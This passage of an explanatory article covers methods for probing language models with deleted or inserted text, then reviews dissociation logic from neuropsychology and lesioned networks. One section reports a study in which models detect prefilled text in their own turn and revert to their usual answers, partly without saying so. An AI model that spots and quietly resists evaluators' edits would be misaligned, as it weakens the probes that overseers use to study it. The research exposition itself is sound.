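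A later model did far better on two of the three kinds of text. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about making evaluations reproducible, reran the benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 98.6 per cent on poems and 100 on number sequences. Language models are therefore not inherently unable to detect missing text. On pull requests the model still scored only 23.4 or 44.7 per cent, depending on the prompt, because it listed many lines that were not missing along with 92.6 or 99.9 per cent of those that were. Its average answer had 26 or 13 lines, when fewer than 4 were missing. With the better prompt, the researchers also raised the score over all examples from 71.3 to 96.1 per cent by dividing the work into smaller batches and repeating those that failed basic checks. Claude Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, so the original scores are a poor guide to current ones.

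*AbsenceBench* also requires a model to detect that text is missing, which a deletion probe does not, since a model can restore the 42 without detecting that a sentence is gone. Conversely, a model might be able to identify the gap if asked but never fill it, because the text makes sense without the missing sentence.

Gaps are harder to find when there is no complete version to compare with. Fox and colleagues gave a model the transcript of a medical consultation and a note based on it, and asked it to judge the note. Across eight versions of the instructions and scoring, the model rated notes with an added or altered fact below the correct note in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. For notes with a missing fact, it did so in only 50 to 63 per cent of pairs, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

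Fox and colleagues then had models list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one. This procedure flagged 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 per cent of the complete notes, compared with 8.3 and 6.5 per cent for the best of the original scoring methods. Most omissions still went unnoticed, but some of the original failures evidently came from how the researchers had set the task.

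### The same error in two places

Where the experimenter puts the text can matter as much as the instructions. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 open non-reasoning models the same errors, in one condition in the user's message and in the other as a prefill in the model's own turn. In one example, the model corrected a user who claimed that 1 + 1 is 3 and explained why the answer is 2, but when the claim was in its own turn, it ended its turn right after the claim.

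Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

The average blind spot was 64.5 per cent. A model would have a blind spot of this size if it reached the right answer 80 per cent of the time when the error was in the user's message and 28.4 per cent of the time when the error was in its own turn. The tests ranged from trivial questions to 448 mathematics solutions containing real errors by language models. Since the models often corrected the same errors when they appeared in the user's message, many of the failures cannot have come from a lack of knowledge.

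Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which Tsui attributes to their training data. Tsui counted words and phrases that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on", in two large collections of reasoning examples. The median example contained 30 in one collection and 170 in the other, while the median was zero in most ordinary training sets. Tsui then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 of the reasoning examples, which reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent.

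Tsui also examined the activations of two models of about this size. The average difference between the two conditions gave a direction associated with the error being in the model's turn. Subtracting this direction at layer 13 made the models correct more errors, while subtracting a random direction of the same size generally had little effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it probably works in some other way.

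Besides the apparent author of the error, the two conditions differ in what the model does next. It begins a reply when the error is in the user's message, but continues from what may look like a finished answer when the error is in its own turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these explanations. The 64.5 per cent is also not an estimate of how often models miss their own mistakes in normal use. When Tsui put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

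If a model does not restore the 42, a useful follow-up is to put the same shortened solution in a user's message and ask for the missing step. Success would show that the model can supply the total, but not that it should have done so in the original probe, because the request reveals that something is missing.

### When the model reacts to the edit

A successful repair can also be misleading if the model is responding to signs that someone has edited its text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using 1,527 harmless preference questions, such as whether the model would choose indie or blockbuster games. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions that the model answered the same way in all seven phrasings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

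They then inserted text in one of three places:

- **In the reasoning.** The model's turn begins with reasoning that leans towards one option and breaks off in the middle of a sentence.
- **In the answer.** The turn begins with about 25 words in favour of one option, also unfinished.
- **In an earlier reply.** The conversation contains a complete reply that the model never gave, after which the user asks for a final answer.

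The inserted text argued for or against the model's usual choice. Wang and colleagues recorded whether the model's final answer departed from the position in that text, and called such a departure resistance. They then asked the model whether all of its earlier text was its own, and counted "not me" as detection. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the inserted text argued against its usual choice, as percentages of all trials.

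| Place of insertion | Detected | Resisted but not detected | Detected but not resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34 | 25 | 11 |
| Answer | 35 | 12 | 28 |
| Earlier reply | 9 | 28 | 4 |

Claude Opus 4.5 never answered "not me" about unaltered text, so its detections did not just reflect a general tendency to deny writing the text. But detection barely predicted resistance, with a correlation of only 0.08 across all the models and conditions.

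To find out what detection and resistance each depend on, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text while keeping its position and arguments. For Claude Opus 4.5, rewording multiplied the odds of detection (the chance of detecting the text divided by the chance of not detecting it) by 4.7, while having the text argue against the model's usual choice multiplied them by only 1.7. Arguing against the usual choice multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, and rewording had little or no effect on resistance once the analysis allowed for differences between questions. Style therefore mainly affected whether the model identified the text as foreign, and preference mainly affected whether it went back to its usual answer.

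The result for resistance held for all eight models, with the odds of resistance 6.5 to 32 times as high when the text argued against the usual choice. The result for detection held for the three Claude models. Rewording made no difference to detection by Gemini 3 Flash, which was more sensitive to the position the text took, and the other four models hardly ever detected the insertions.

Resistance matters more for a deletion probe, because a return to the usual answer counts as a textual repair. The experimenter might conclude that the model reconstructed what was missing, when it had disregarded the altered text and answered the question afresh. The continuation may not mention the change. Wang and colleagues had a model classify 596 continuations in which Claude Opus 4.5 resisted, and about 40 per cent gave the usual answer without acknowledging the inserted position. Discarding the continuations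 that mention a change would therefore leave many of these cases in the data.

It is less clear that resistance involves any awareness of the edit. A model with a strong preference may return to it whether or not the text seems foreign. Consistent with this, resistance rose steeply the more consistently Claude Opus 4.5 had made the same choice beforehand, while detection stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues say that their experiments cannot separate awareness from such habits without access to the model's internals. They also inserted opinions, so the size of the effect could be quite different when a line of arithmetic is deleted, which puts no foreign opinion in the text.

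Asking a model about an edit can change the result. When Wang and colleagues used their most effective question, Claude Opus 4.5 detected about 95 per cent of the insertions in its reasoning. A warning at the start of the conversation raised its resistance to inserted text by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the text was. Without such prompting, models almost never commented on the edits. In a separate set of 2,772 items based on ordinary conversations, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on a replaced reply when asked only to continue.

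Some apparent detection also comes from features of the transcript that have little to do with who wrote it. On software tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than unsuccessful work. In another test, the evaluation software had inserted hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its answer, and removing them changed the results substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 also disowned 88 per cent of transcripts in which an assistant had behaved badly, but the test included no transcripts of its own bad behaviour, so the false positive rate is unknown.

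### Separating a repair from a reaction

The most useful control is an edit that leaves the content in place. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction* rewrote notes without removing the evidence. For two of the three possible answers, the rewriting hardly affected accuracy (93.2 per cent before and 92.9 after). For the third, accuracy fell from 92.0 to 68.0 per cent. Without this control, one might have blamed the whole loss on missing evidence.

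For the library sum, the experimenter can combine the deletion with rewording. The model continues from four versions of the solution, each without its last sentence. The sentence with the 42 is either present or deleted, and the rest is either in the model's own words or reworded by another model. Suppose the table gives the percentage of continuations in which the model adds up the shelves.

| Wording | 42 present | 42 deleted |
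|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 6 | 83 |
| Another model's | 21 | 88 |

Deleting the total raises the rate by 77 points in one row and 67 in the other, so most of the effect comes from the deletion. Rewording alone raises it by 15 points even though nothing is missing, so that part is a reaction to the edit. If the rate with rewording alone had been 80 instead of 21, the 88 beneath "42 deleted" would be almost no evidence about the missing total.

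A deletion can also disturb the text just by leaving an awkward join. To check for this, the experimenter can delete a sentence of similar length that the solution does not depend on, such as an opening remark. If the model then adds up the shelves again with the 42 still on the page, it is probably reacting to the join.

If the probe needs replacement text and resampling takes too much compute, another writer can imitate examples of the model's work. Wang and colleagues gave the model that wrote the insertions five of the target model's normal answers to imitate. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate in the three conditions fell from 34, 35 and 9 per cent to 6, 0 and 0 per cent. Resistance fell by less, so a model can still return to its usual answer when the inserted text matches its style. The experimenter should also inspect the exact text that the software sends, including any hidden tags,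 and run some continuations from unaltered text. The experimenter should ask about tampering only after the continuation, so that the questions cannot affect it.

None of this distinguishes a model that continues the shortened solution from one that ignores it and starts again. Telling them apart requires the remaining text to include a detail that the model could not get from the question, such as the opening "Call the number of books at the start K." If the model then writes "K = 23 + 19 = 42", it is using the solution it was given. If it solves the whole problem without mentioning K, it may well have started again. Giving the model the same solution with the 42 still in place shows how often it drops the K anyway.

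## Reading single and double dissociations

Suppose some disturbance stops a model from restoring the 42 but leaves it able to subtract 15 from a total in the prompt. This single dissociation does not establish that adding up the shelves has a component of its own, because restoring the total may simply be harder. If so, almost any disturbance would affect it before the subtraction. Neuropsychologists have argued about this problem since the 1950s. Much of their reasoning is about patterns of scores rather than brains, so most of it applies to language models too.

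### Why Teuber asked for two dissociations

In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed the finding that damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. He wanted to know whether these areas serve vision in particular. Teuber thought that showing the same damage left discrimination by touch intact would not be enough to establish this, partly because of experiments on rats that Davies (2010) describes in *Double Dissociation*.

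Karl Lashley reported in 1930 that rats lost the habit of running a complex maze if he destroyed more than about 15 per cent of the cortex, wherever the damage was. They kept the habit of running a simpler maze after losing as much as 50 per cent. A rat that had lost 30 per cent would therefore fail in the complex maze but run the simple one as before. That is a single dissociation, even though on Lashley's account both habits could depend on the same tissue.

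Teuber argued that impaired vision with normal touch might likewise mean only that temporal damage affects vision more easily than touch. He called this "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization". Better evidence would come from a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who could still discriminate by sight but not by touch. This patient's loss would show that touch does not survive every injury, so its survival in the first patient would need another explanation. The second patient's normal vision would show that vision does not depend on the whole brain. Teuber called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

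Teuber described a double dissociation as what was needed for "conclusive proof", which goes too far. Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically from the evidence, though he later called the argument pragmatic "but no less valuable for that". Teuber also had no comparable evidence about hearing, so even a perfect double dissociation between sight and touch would not have shown that the temporal lobes serve sight alone.

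Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped Teuber's requirement that the two patients have damage in different places. They study patients to learn about the components of the mind, wherever in the brain those components are. This is closer to what people usually want to know about a language model.

### HM and KF

The best-known double dissociation involves two patients with memory problems. HM had severe epilepsy, and in 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes. Scoville and Milner's *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957) reports that his IQ afterwards was 112, slightly higher than before, but that he forgot events almost as fast as they happened. Half an hour after lunch, he could not remember having eaten. He could remember a three-figure number for several minutes, but forgot it as soon as he turned to something else.

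Warrington and Shallice (1969) described KF, then 28, in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*. A motorcycle accident eleven years earlier had damaged the left side of his brain, and he could hardly repeat anything longer than a single word, letter or digit. Yet his memory for everyday events was good. The table compares him with HM, using Davies's figure for HM's digit span.

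| Test | HM | KF |
|---|---|---|
| Digits repeated in order | 6 | 2, and reliably only 1 |
| Learning pairs of words | Zero on the hard pairs, low on the easy ones, no improvement with practice | 14.5 points (average for his age 15.7) |

Both patients took the word-pair test from the Wechsler Memory Scale. Six hours after learning the ten pairs, KF still remembered nine. He also learned a list of ten words in seven attempts, compared with an average of nine for healthy people, and remembered seven of the words two months later.

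Before blaming short-term memory, Warrington and Shallice had to rule out simpler explanations. KF might have misheard the digits, so they read him lists at the usual speed and asked him to tap whenever a particular number or letter came up, and he caught 39 out of 40. He might have had trouble speaking, so they let him point to the digits on a card, but he did no better overall. The number of items he had to remember made the task hard for him.

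In the 1960s, most psychologists thought information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. HM fits this hierarchical model, because his operation could have removed something that only long-term memory needs. KF doesn't, because his poor short-term memory should have made it hard for him to learn anything new. Tim Shallice later recalled that when Elizabeth Warrington first suggested what was wrong with KF, he told her it was theoretically impossible. KF's case made it much more plausible that information can reach long-term memory by a route that bypasses the store used for repeating digits.

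KF's case alone was evidence against the hierarchical model, but it didn't show that short-term and long-term memory have separate components. Repeating digits might just be easier to disrupt than learning word pairs. HM's case makes that unlikely, because he could still repeat digits but could no longer learn word pairs.

The names "short-term memory" and "long-term memory" are both rather broad for what these tests measured. KF repeated 19 of 20 pairs of digits when he saw them in print but only 12 of 20 when he heard them, so his problem was mainly with spoken material. The words he learned were also ones he already knew. According to *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* (Norris, 2017), patients like KF generally have little difficulty learning new associations between familiar things but do have trouble learning new words. So at least one kind of long-term learning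 may need the store that KF had lost.

### What the inference assumes

Davies lists three assumptions that researchers need in order to draw conclusions about normal memory from such patients.

The first is modularity, which means that the mind has components that work somewhat independently of each other, and without such components there would be nothing for a dissociation to separate.

Subtractivity is the assumption that damage can remove or impair components, or the connections between them, but cannot add new ones. KF's published tests came eleven years after his accident. If his brain had built a new route into long-term memory in that time, his scores would not show that healthy people have such a route. A patient who finds a new way to use the remaining components does not violate the assumption, but can still mislead the researcher, because a normal score might come from an unusual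 strategy.

Universality is the assumption that all healthy people have the same components, connected in the same way. Combining the results from HM and KF makes sense only if their memory systems had the same structure before the damage. Even then, the damage itself can differ between patients. Alfonso Caramazza argued in 1986 that averaging patients' scores is unjustified unless their damage is the same in every way that matters to the theory, which is why the field relies so much on single cases.

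Some of these assumptions are easier to justify for a language model. An experimenter can disturb two copies of the same network in different ways, so universality is needed only to extend the conclusion to other models. Removing an attention head adds no new component, although self-repair may hide the effect of the loss. Modularity is harder to justify. Garg and Beck's small network, for example, did not depend on any one group of heads within a layer.

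But deleting text does not damage any component, so these assumptions do not help interpret the result. Suppose a model is given two separate tasks about the library. In one it must work out the total on the shelves, and in the other it reads that the total was 42 and must say how many books are left. If the experimenter deletes the 19 from the text, the model can no longer find the total but can still do the subtraction. If the experimenter deletes the 15 instead, the reverse happens. This is a perfect double dissociation, but it shows only which numbers each task requires.

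### How one resource can imitate two components

Even when the damage is real, a double dissociation may have a simpler explanation. In a 1988 book, Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are more demanding, so this pattern does not show that common and rare words have separate components. Shallice called this kind of dissociation a resource artefact.

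To make the idea precise, suppose that one system performs two tasks and has an amount of resource $r$, which is 1 in a healthy person. Damage reduces $r$, and a reduction in $r$ never improves performance on either task. The tasks can still respond to damage quite differently:

$$g_{\text{I}}(r) = \begin{cases} 95 & \text{if } r \ge 0.4 \\ 10 & \text{if } r < 0.4 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad g_{\text{II}}(r) = 100\,r$$

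Performance on Task I is unaffected until the damage reaches a certain point and then collapses, while performance on Task II gets steadily worse as damage increases. Patient A has moderate damage and patient B has severe damage.

| | Resource $r$ | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 1.0 | 95 | 100 |
| Patient A | 0.6 | 95 | 60 |
| Patient B | 0.3 | 10 | 30 |

Two patients can do better on opposite tasks even when they differ only in how much of the same resource they have left. For example, patient A might be much better at Task I than at Task II, and patient B better at Task II than at Task I, while A scores higher than B on both tasks. This pattern therefore doesn't show that each patient has lost a different component.

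This is the weak pattern of double dissociation, in which each patient does significantly better on a different task. It is weak partly because it compares scores on different tasks, which may not have a common scale. If Task II were scored as $100r^2$ instead of $100r$, patient B would score 9 on it and still score 10 on Task I. The reversal would disappear even though the patient had not changed.

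A common remedy is to compare each patient with healthy people and require a normal score on one task and an impaired score on the other. Shallice called a dissociation that meets this requirement classical. The requirement rules out the example above, because patient B is impaired on both tasks, but borderline scores can still produce a misleading double dissociation. Suppose a normal score on either task is 80 or above, and that A scores 95 on Task I and 79 on Task II, while B scores 50 and 81. Both dissociations are classical, but the patients differ by only 2 points on Task II, which could easily be measurement error. A single resource could then explain both patients' scores, if Task I is more sensitive than Task II to the difference in damage between them.

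### A pattern that one resource cannot produce

The solution is to compare the patients with each other on the same task. In the strong pattern, patient A does significantly better than patient B on Task I and significantly worse on Task II.

One resource cannot produce this pattern, apart from measurement error, as long as less of the resource never improves performance. One of the patients must have at least as much of it as the other. If that is A, then $r_A \ge r_B$, and therefore

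$$g_{\text{I}}(r_A) \ge g_{\text{I}}(r_B) \quad \text{and} \quad g_{\text{II}}(r_A) \ge g_{\text{II}}(r_B)$$

So B cannot do better than A on either task. If B has more of the resource, then by the same argument A cannot do better than B on either task. The exact shapes of the curves and the units of the scores don't matter, because each comparison is between scores on the same task.

HM and KF show the strong pattern. HM could repeat more digits than KF, and KF learned the word pairs far better than HM.

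More recent patients show why it is worth checking each pair. *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients* (Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues, 2025) compared nine people who were poor at repeating lists but good at understanding and producing single words with a tenth patient, HS, who had the opposite problem. HS repeated 39 of 60 digit lists correctly and named 10 of 20 pictures. Patient KK repeated 18 lists and named 19 pictures. Both differences are significant, so HS and KK show the strong pattern, although HS was also well below the healthy average of 55 lists. Patient PB named all 20 pictures and repeated 35 lists, but the four-list difference between PB and HS was not significant, so that pair does not show the strong pattern. Six of the nine patients were significantly worse than HS at repeating digits.

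Bormann and colleagues concluded that short-term memory for words is independent of long-term memory and word processing. Majerus, Cowan and Oberauer (2026), in *No evidence yet for functional independence of verbal short-term memory*, disagree. They argue that repeating a list requires recognising the words and saying them again, and that damage to other parts of the language system need not interfere with this. HS's results fit their argument, because she repeated all 40 single words correctly in another test. Her trouble naming pictures may therefore have come from a part of the language system that is not needed for repeating lists. Majerus and colleagues think a fair comparison would use the same words in both tasks.

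They also cite a computer model in which words fade from memory too quickly. Mild damage mainly affected the repetition of lists, while severe damage affected single words as well. This single-resource explanation could account for patients like KK but not for HS's poor naming, which would require a second kind of damage. The strong pattern therefore still counts against a single resource, but it does not establish that the division is between short-term memory and language.

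Logie (2026) defends Bormann and colleagues in a reply, *The status and interpretation of neuropsychological evidence*, but wonders whether the disagreement is partly about labels. Repeating a list of words is a memory task because the words are gone when the person responds, and a language task because it involves words. Logie suggests damaging computer models of the competing theories to see which reproduce the patients' results, and this would probably do more to settle the disagreement than arguing over labels.

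Even when there really are two components, each task may use both of them. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the working fractions of two components, and suppose that the scores are

$$\text{Task I} = 80\,m_1 + 20\,m_2 \qquad\qquad \text{Task II} = 20\,m_1 + 80\,m_2$$

A patient who has lost half of the second component scores 90 and 60, and one who has lost half of the first scores 60 and 90. This is the strong pattern, even though both tasks use both components. For the library, one disturbance could likewise affect mainly the addition and another mainly the subtraction, even if the model uses the same two components for both.

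A double dissociation may appear even when there are no distinct components. In Shallice's example, damage affecting different parts of the visual field might leave one person able to see normally at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another with the reverse problem. It makes little sense to infer separate components for 9 and 15 degrees, since both belong to a continuous map. Researchers have also produced double dissociations in simulated networks without separate modules.

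### Reversed association

The argument against a single resource assumes that more of it never makes performance worse, but some processes help one measure and harm another. In the solution that begins "Call the number of books at the start K," a model with a stronger tendency to start again from the question might restore the 42 more often but keep the K less often. If two prompts differed only in how much they encouraged starting again, one would then produce more restored totals and the other more uses of K, so a single tendency would produce what looks like the strong pattern.

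Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a test called reversed association that covers this case too. They pointed out that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, and they objected to the usual assumption that a manipulation affects one process and leaves the others alone. Reversed association does not require any task to be unaffected, which is a practical advantage because it is difficult to show that a disturbance has no effect at all.

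Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, give a formal definition. Let $t_1(v)$ and $t_2(v)$ be the performance on two tasks in condition $v$. There is a reversed association if two conditions $v_1$ and $v_2$ satisfy

$$t_1(v_1) > t_1(v_2) \quad \text{and} \quad t_2(v_1) > t_2(v_2)$$

and two conditions $v_3$ and $v_4$, which may overlap with the others, satisfy

$$t_1(v_3) > t_1(v_4) \quad \text{and} \quad t_2(v_3) < t_2(v_4)$$

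In this pattern, performance on the two tasks rises together between some conditions and moves in opposite directions between others. Three conditions can be enough to show it. Suppose the 42 returns in 50, 70 and 90 per cent of continuations under three prompts, and the model keeps the K in 30, 60 and 20 per cent. Both rates rise from the first prompt to the second, but from the second to the third the rate for the 42 rises while the rate for the K falls.

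Now suppose that a single process $p$ determines both scores, so that $t_1 = g_1(p)$ and $t_2 = g_2(p)$. Suppose also that both functions are monotonic, meaning that each one either never falls or never rises as $p$ increases. There are two possibilities:

- If both functions go in the same direction, a change in $p$ can never raise one score and lower the other. The movement in opposite directions is impossible.
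- If one function goes up and the other goes down, a change in $p$ can never raise both scores. The joint rise is impossible.

A reversed association requires both kinds of movement, so under these assumptions it rules out a single process. The tendency to start again from the question could explain the change from the second prompt to the third, but not the change from the first to the second.

The test needs a fair amount of data because it has to detect four differences. With four separate conditions and an 80 per cent chance of detecting each difference, the chance of detecting all four is only $0.8^4$, or 41 per cent. The experimenter should also choose the conditions in advance, because with enough to pick from, some will probably show the pattern by chance.

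### When a score peaks in the middle

The proof fails if either score can rise and then fall as the process increases. The F1 score that *AbsenceBench* uses for finding missing lines probably behaves this way. A model that lists very few lines will overlook most of the missing ones, and one that lists nearly every line will be wrong most of the time. As the model becomes more willing to list lines, F1 will usually rise and then fall, while the share of missing lines it finds can only rise. These two scores could therefore show a reversed association even if only the model's willingness to list lines changed.

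Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, discuss a similar problem with the percentage of correct answers in detection tasks. One way to avoid it is to report two simpler scores: how often a person detects something that is there, and how often they report something that is not. Both rise as the person becomes more willing to say yes. For missing lines, the experimenter could report the share of missing lines that the model lists and the share of lines still present that it wrongly lists as missing.

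Dunn and colleagues regard monotonicity as a mild assumption, because without it a higher score might not mean more of what the test is supposed to measure. They accept that a researcher who finds a reversed association may have to decide whether more than one process is involved or one of the scores is not monotonic.

### Two processes that cannot vary separately

Even if a reversed association does come from two processes, they may not be independent. Dunn and Kirsner had claimed that they must be. Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this with an example in which one process completely determines the other:

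$$t_1 = p_1 + p_2, \qquad p_2 = -(p_1)^2, \qquad p_1 \ge 0$$

An increase in either process, with the other held fixed, raises $t_1$. But the two cannot change separately, because $p_2$ falls whenever $p_1$ rises. Substituting one equation into the other gives

$$t_1 = p_1 - (p_1)^2$$

which rises until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and then falls. To complete the example, suppose that the second task depends only on the first process, so that $t_2 = p_1$.

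| Condition | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $t_1$ | $t_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.81 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Both scores rise from condition 1 to condition 2. From condition 2 to condition 3, $t_1$ falls and $t_2$ rises. This is a reversed association between two tasks whose processes always change together. (The negative numbers are not important. Adding 1 to $p_2$ would make every value in the table positive and leave the pattern the same.)

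Separateness, as defined for the library sum, means that one could disturb a component on its own. The example shows that a reversed association does not establish this. The conclusions an experimenter can draw from a reversed association depend on what they assume about the functions involved, as Kadlec and van Rooij worked out for models with one or two processes.

| Assumption | What a reversed association rules out |
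|---|---|
| At most one of the two performance functions is monotonic | Nothing |
| Both performance functions are monotonic | A single process |
| The function linking the two processes is monotonic too | Also two linked processes that each serve only one task |
| All these functions are monotonic in the same direction | Any two processes where one determines the other |

The assumption in the last row excludes the counterexample, in which the second process falls as the first rises. But it is a strong assumption, and it makes the reversed association unnecessary. If every function goes in the same direction, one score rising while the other falls is enough to rule out a single process.

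It is also debatable whether the counterexample really has two processes. Dunn and Kirsner treated two processes as equivalent to one if either determines the other, and $t_1 = p_1 - (p_1)^2$ can describe a single process whose score peaks in the middle. Kadlec and van Rooij reply that two different things are still two even if they are related. Both descriptions predict the same scores, so the scores can't be used to decide between them.

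### Counting what varies

A more general method, state-trace analysis, plots performance on one task against performance on the other, with one point for each condition. The points lie on a single curve if only one quantity varies, but can spread over an area if two vary independently. These cases are hard to tell apart with only a few points, because some curve can always be drawn through them. Dunn and colleagues therefore usually assume that the curve is monotonic, meaning that it only rises or only falls.

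Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, argue that assuming monotonicity is unnecessary and makes the method much less useful. In their example, a model of how people sort objects into categories, varying only the attention given to one feature produced a curve that rose and then fell. A researcher who assumed monotonicity would have concluded that more than one parameter was varying. With enough points, the researcher could have seen that they lay on a single curve. Studies of patients rarely yield that many points, but an experimenter can run a language model at dozens of noise levels, so the assumption may often be unnecessary there.

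Neither pair of opponents thinks the plot can show how many systems there are, because one system may have several quantities that vary. A model searching for missing lines might differ between conditions both in how well it distinguishes them from the rest and in how readily it lists a line as missing. If the two vary independently, the points will spread over an area even if a single mechanism does all the searching.

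## Judging whether a double dissociation shows separate components

Researchers can use artificial neural networks to check whether a double dissociation shows separate components, because they know how a network was built before they damage it. Neuropsychologists can't check this directly in patients. Since the 1990s, researchers have trained small networks to read words or form past tenses, removed some of the connections and tested the damaged networks. Several of these networks showed double dissociations between tasks that did not have separate components.

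### Concrete and abstract words

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), describes two patients with reading problems. PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words, which name things one can see or touch, but only 13 per cent of abstract words. CAV could read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. This is the strong pattern, but it may not be enough to show that people have separate components for reading concrete and abstract words.

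In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) produced a similar pattern with a network that had no such components. It learned 40 words in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "rope" and "role". Signals passed from letter units through ten intermediate units to 98 meaning units, each standing for a feature such as "made of metal" or "relates to money". Ten clean-up units exchanged signals with the meaning units and gradually corrected the rough first meaning. Another part of the network then turned the meaning into speech sounds. Plaut and Shallice assumed that concrete words have richer meanings, so they gave concrete words 18.2 features on average and abstract words 4.7.

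They removed a random share of one set of connections at a time and repeated each kind of damage 50 times. The table gives the average percentage of words the network still read correctly.

| Connections removed | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent of those from letter units to intermediate units | 52.7 | 25.4 |
| 70 per cent of those from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4 | 42.7 |

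This is the strong pattern again, but both kinds of word use both sets of connections. Plaut and Shallice explain the difference by the number of features. Concrete words have more features, so they send stronger signals to the clean-up units and get more help from them. This helps concrete words survive damage to the earlier connections fairly well, but they suffer more than abstract words when the clean-up fails. The advantage for abstract words appeared only after severe damage. When Plaut and Shallice removed 20 per cent of the connections to the clean-up units, the scores were almost equal (78.9 and 78.8).

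Some of their evidence supports this explanation. Concrete words drove most clean-up units almost fully on or off, while abstract words tended to leave them in between. But if abstract words relied more on the earlier connections, one might also expect their meanings to be better organised before clean-up began, and the researchers found the opposite.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined the same network and described it as having no separable components. Bullinaria accepts the results but thinks the disagreement is largely about the word "module". One can disturb the connections to the clean-up units alone, which is what separateness meant for the library sum, but the network has no component for concrete words. The double dissociation correctly indicates that more than one thing can go wrong, but the names of the two tasks are a poor guide to what those things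 are.

### Opposite deficits from the same connections

A double dissociation from damage to just one set of connections would be a more serious challenge. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, looked for this in a simpler network. It had letter units and meaning units, with connections from the letters to the meanings and among the meaning units, but no intermediate or clean-up units. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, starting from different random weights. They then made ten copies of each version and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of one set of connections at random. They measured error as the distance between the meaning pattern the network produced and the correct one.

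After damage to the connections from letters to meanings, most networks had larger errors on abstract words, but at every level of damage some had larger errors on concrete words. After damage to the connections among the meaning units, every network had larger errors on concrete words, apart from a few borderline cases when the damage was light.

Malharin and colleagues count the first result as a double dissociation because some networks fell on each side of the line where the two errors are equal. This criterion is a lenient version of the weak pattern, since it does not require the differences to be larger than chance would produce.

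The line of equal error is also biased, because the distance depends on how many features a word has. If a network misses a share $f$ of a word's $n$ features and gets everything else right, the distance is $\sqrt{fn}$. With the average numbers of features in the earlier network, losing half of them gives a distance of 3.0 for a concrete word and 1.5 for an abstract one. Losing the same share of features from both kinds of word can therefore look like a problem with concrete words. This may explain part of the result for connections among the meaning units, but not the larger errors on abstract words after damage to the other set of connections.

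Some pairs among the 100 networks would almost certainly show the strong pattern, with one better on concrete words and the other on abstract words, but that means little without a test of the size of the differences. If the two errors followed a normal distribution with a correlation as high as 0.9, the chance that two random networks would rank in opposite orders is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin 0.9}{\pi} \approx 0.14$$

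A hundred networks form 4,950 pairs, so about 700 pairs would have the right ordering by chance alone. Malharin and colleagues say the networks appear to be randomly distributed, with copies of the same original mixed in among the others.

Scatter in a network differs a little from measurement error in a patient, because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same answers every time. The differences are real, but they may depend on which connections the damage happened to hit and which words needed them. To test for this dependence, one could choose the networks with the most extreme differences on half the words and then compare them on the other half. If the differences disappeared, the networks would have no general problem with concrete or abstract words.

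### How rare cases become evidence

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that scatter could also explain some double dissociations in patients. They trained a network to form English plurals and past tenses, then tested 1,065 damaged versions of it, each missing a random 3 per cent of its connections. The scores formed a skewed bell curve. Some damaged networks were good at regular verbs and poor at irregular nouns, and others showed the reverse pattern.

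The small number of irregular nouns probably contributed to this. The undamaged network got only 20 of them right, so each one counted for 5 percentage points of the score. If each noun had an independent 70 per cent chance of still being correct after the damage, the standard deviation of the score would be about 10 points, and scores anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent would be unremarkable.

Davies describes a larger experiment that Plunkett and Bandelow published in 2006. They damaged a similar network 13,720 times, removing 1 per cent of the connections each time. In 126 cases, the network kept at least 95 per cent of its normal performance on regular verbs but no more than half on irregular verbs. Only one case showed the reverse. The chance that two networks picked at random would form a double dissociation is therefore tiny:

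$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720} \approx 1.3 \text{ in a million}$$

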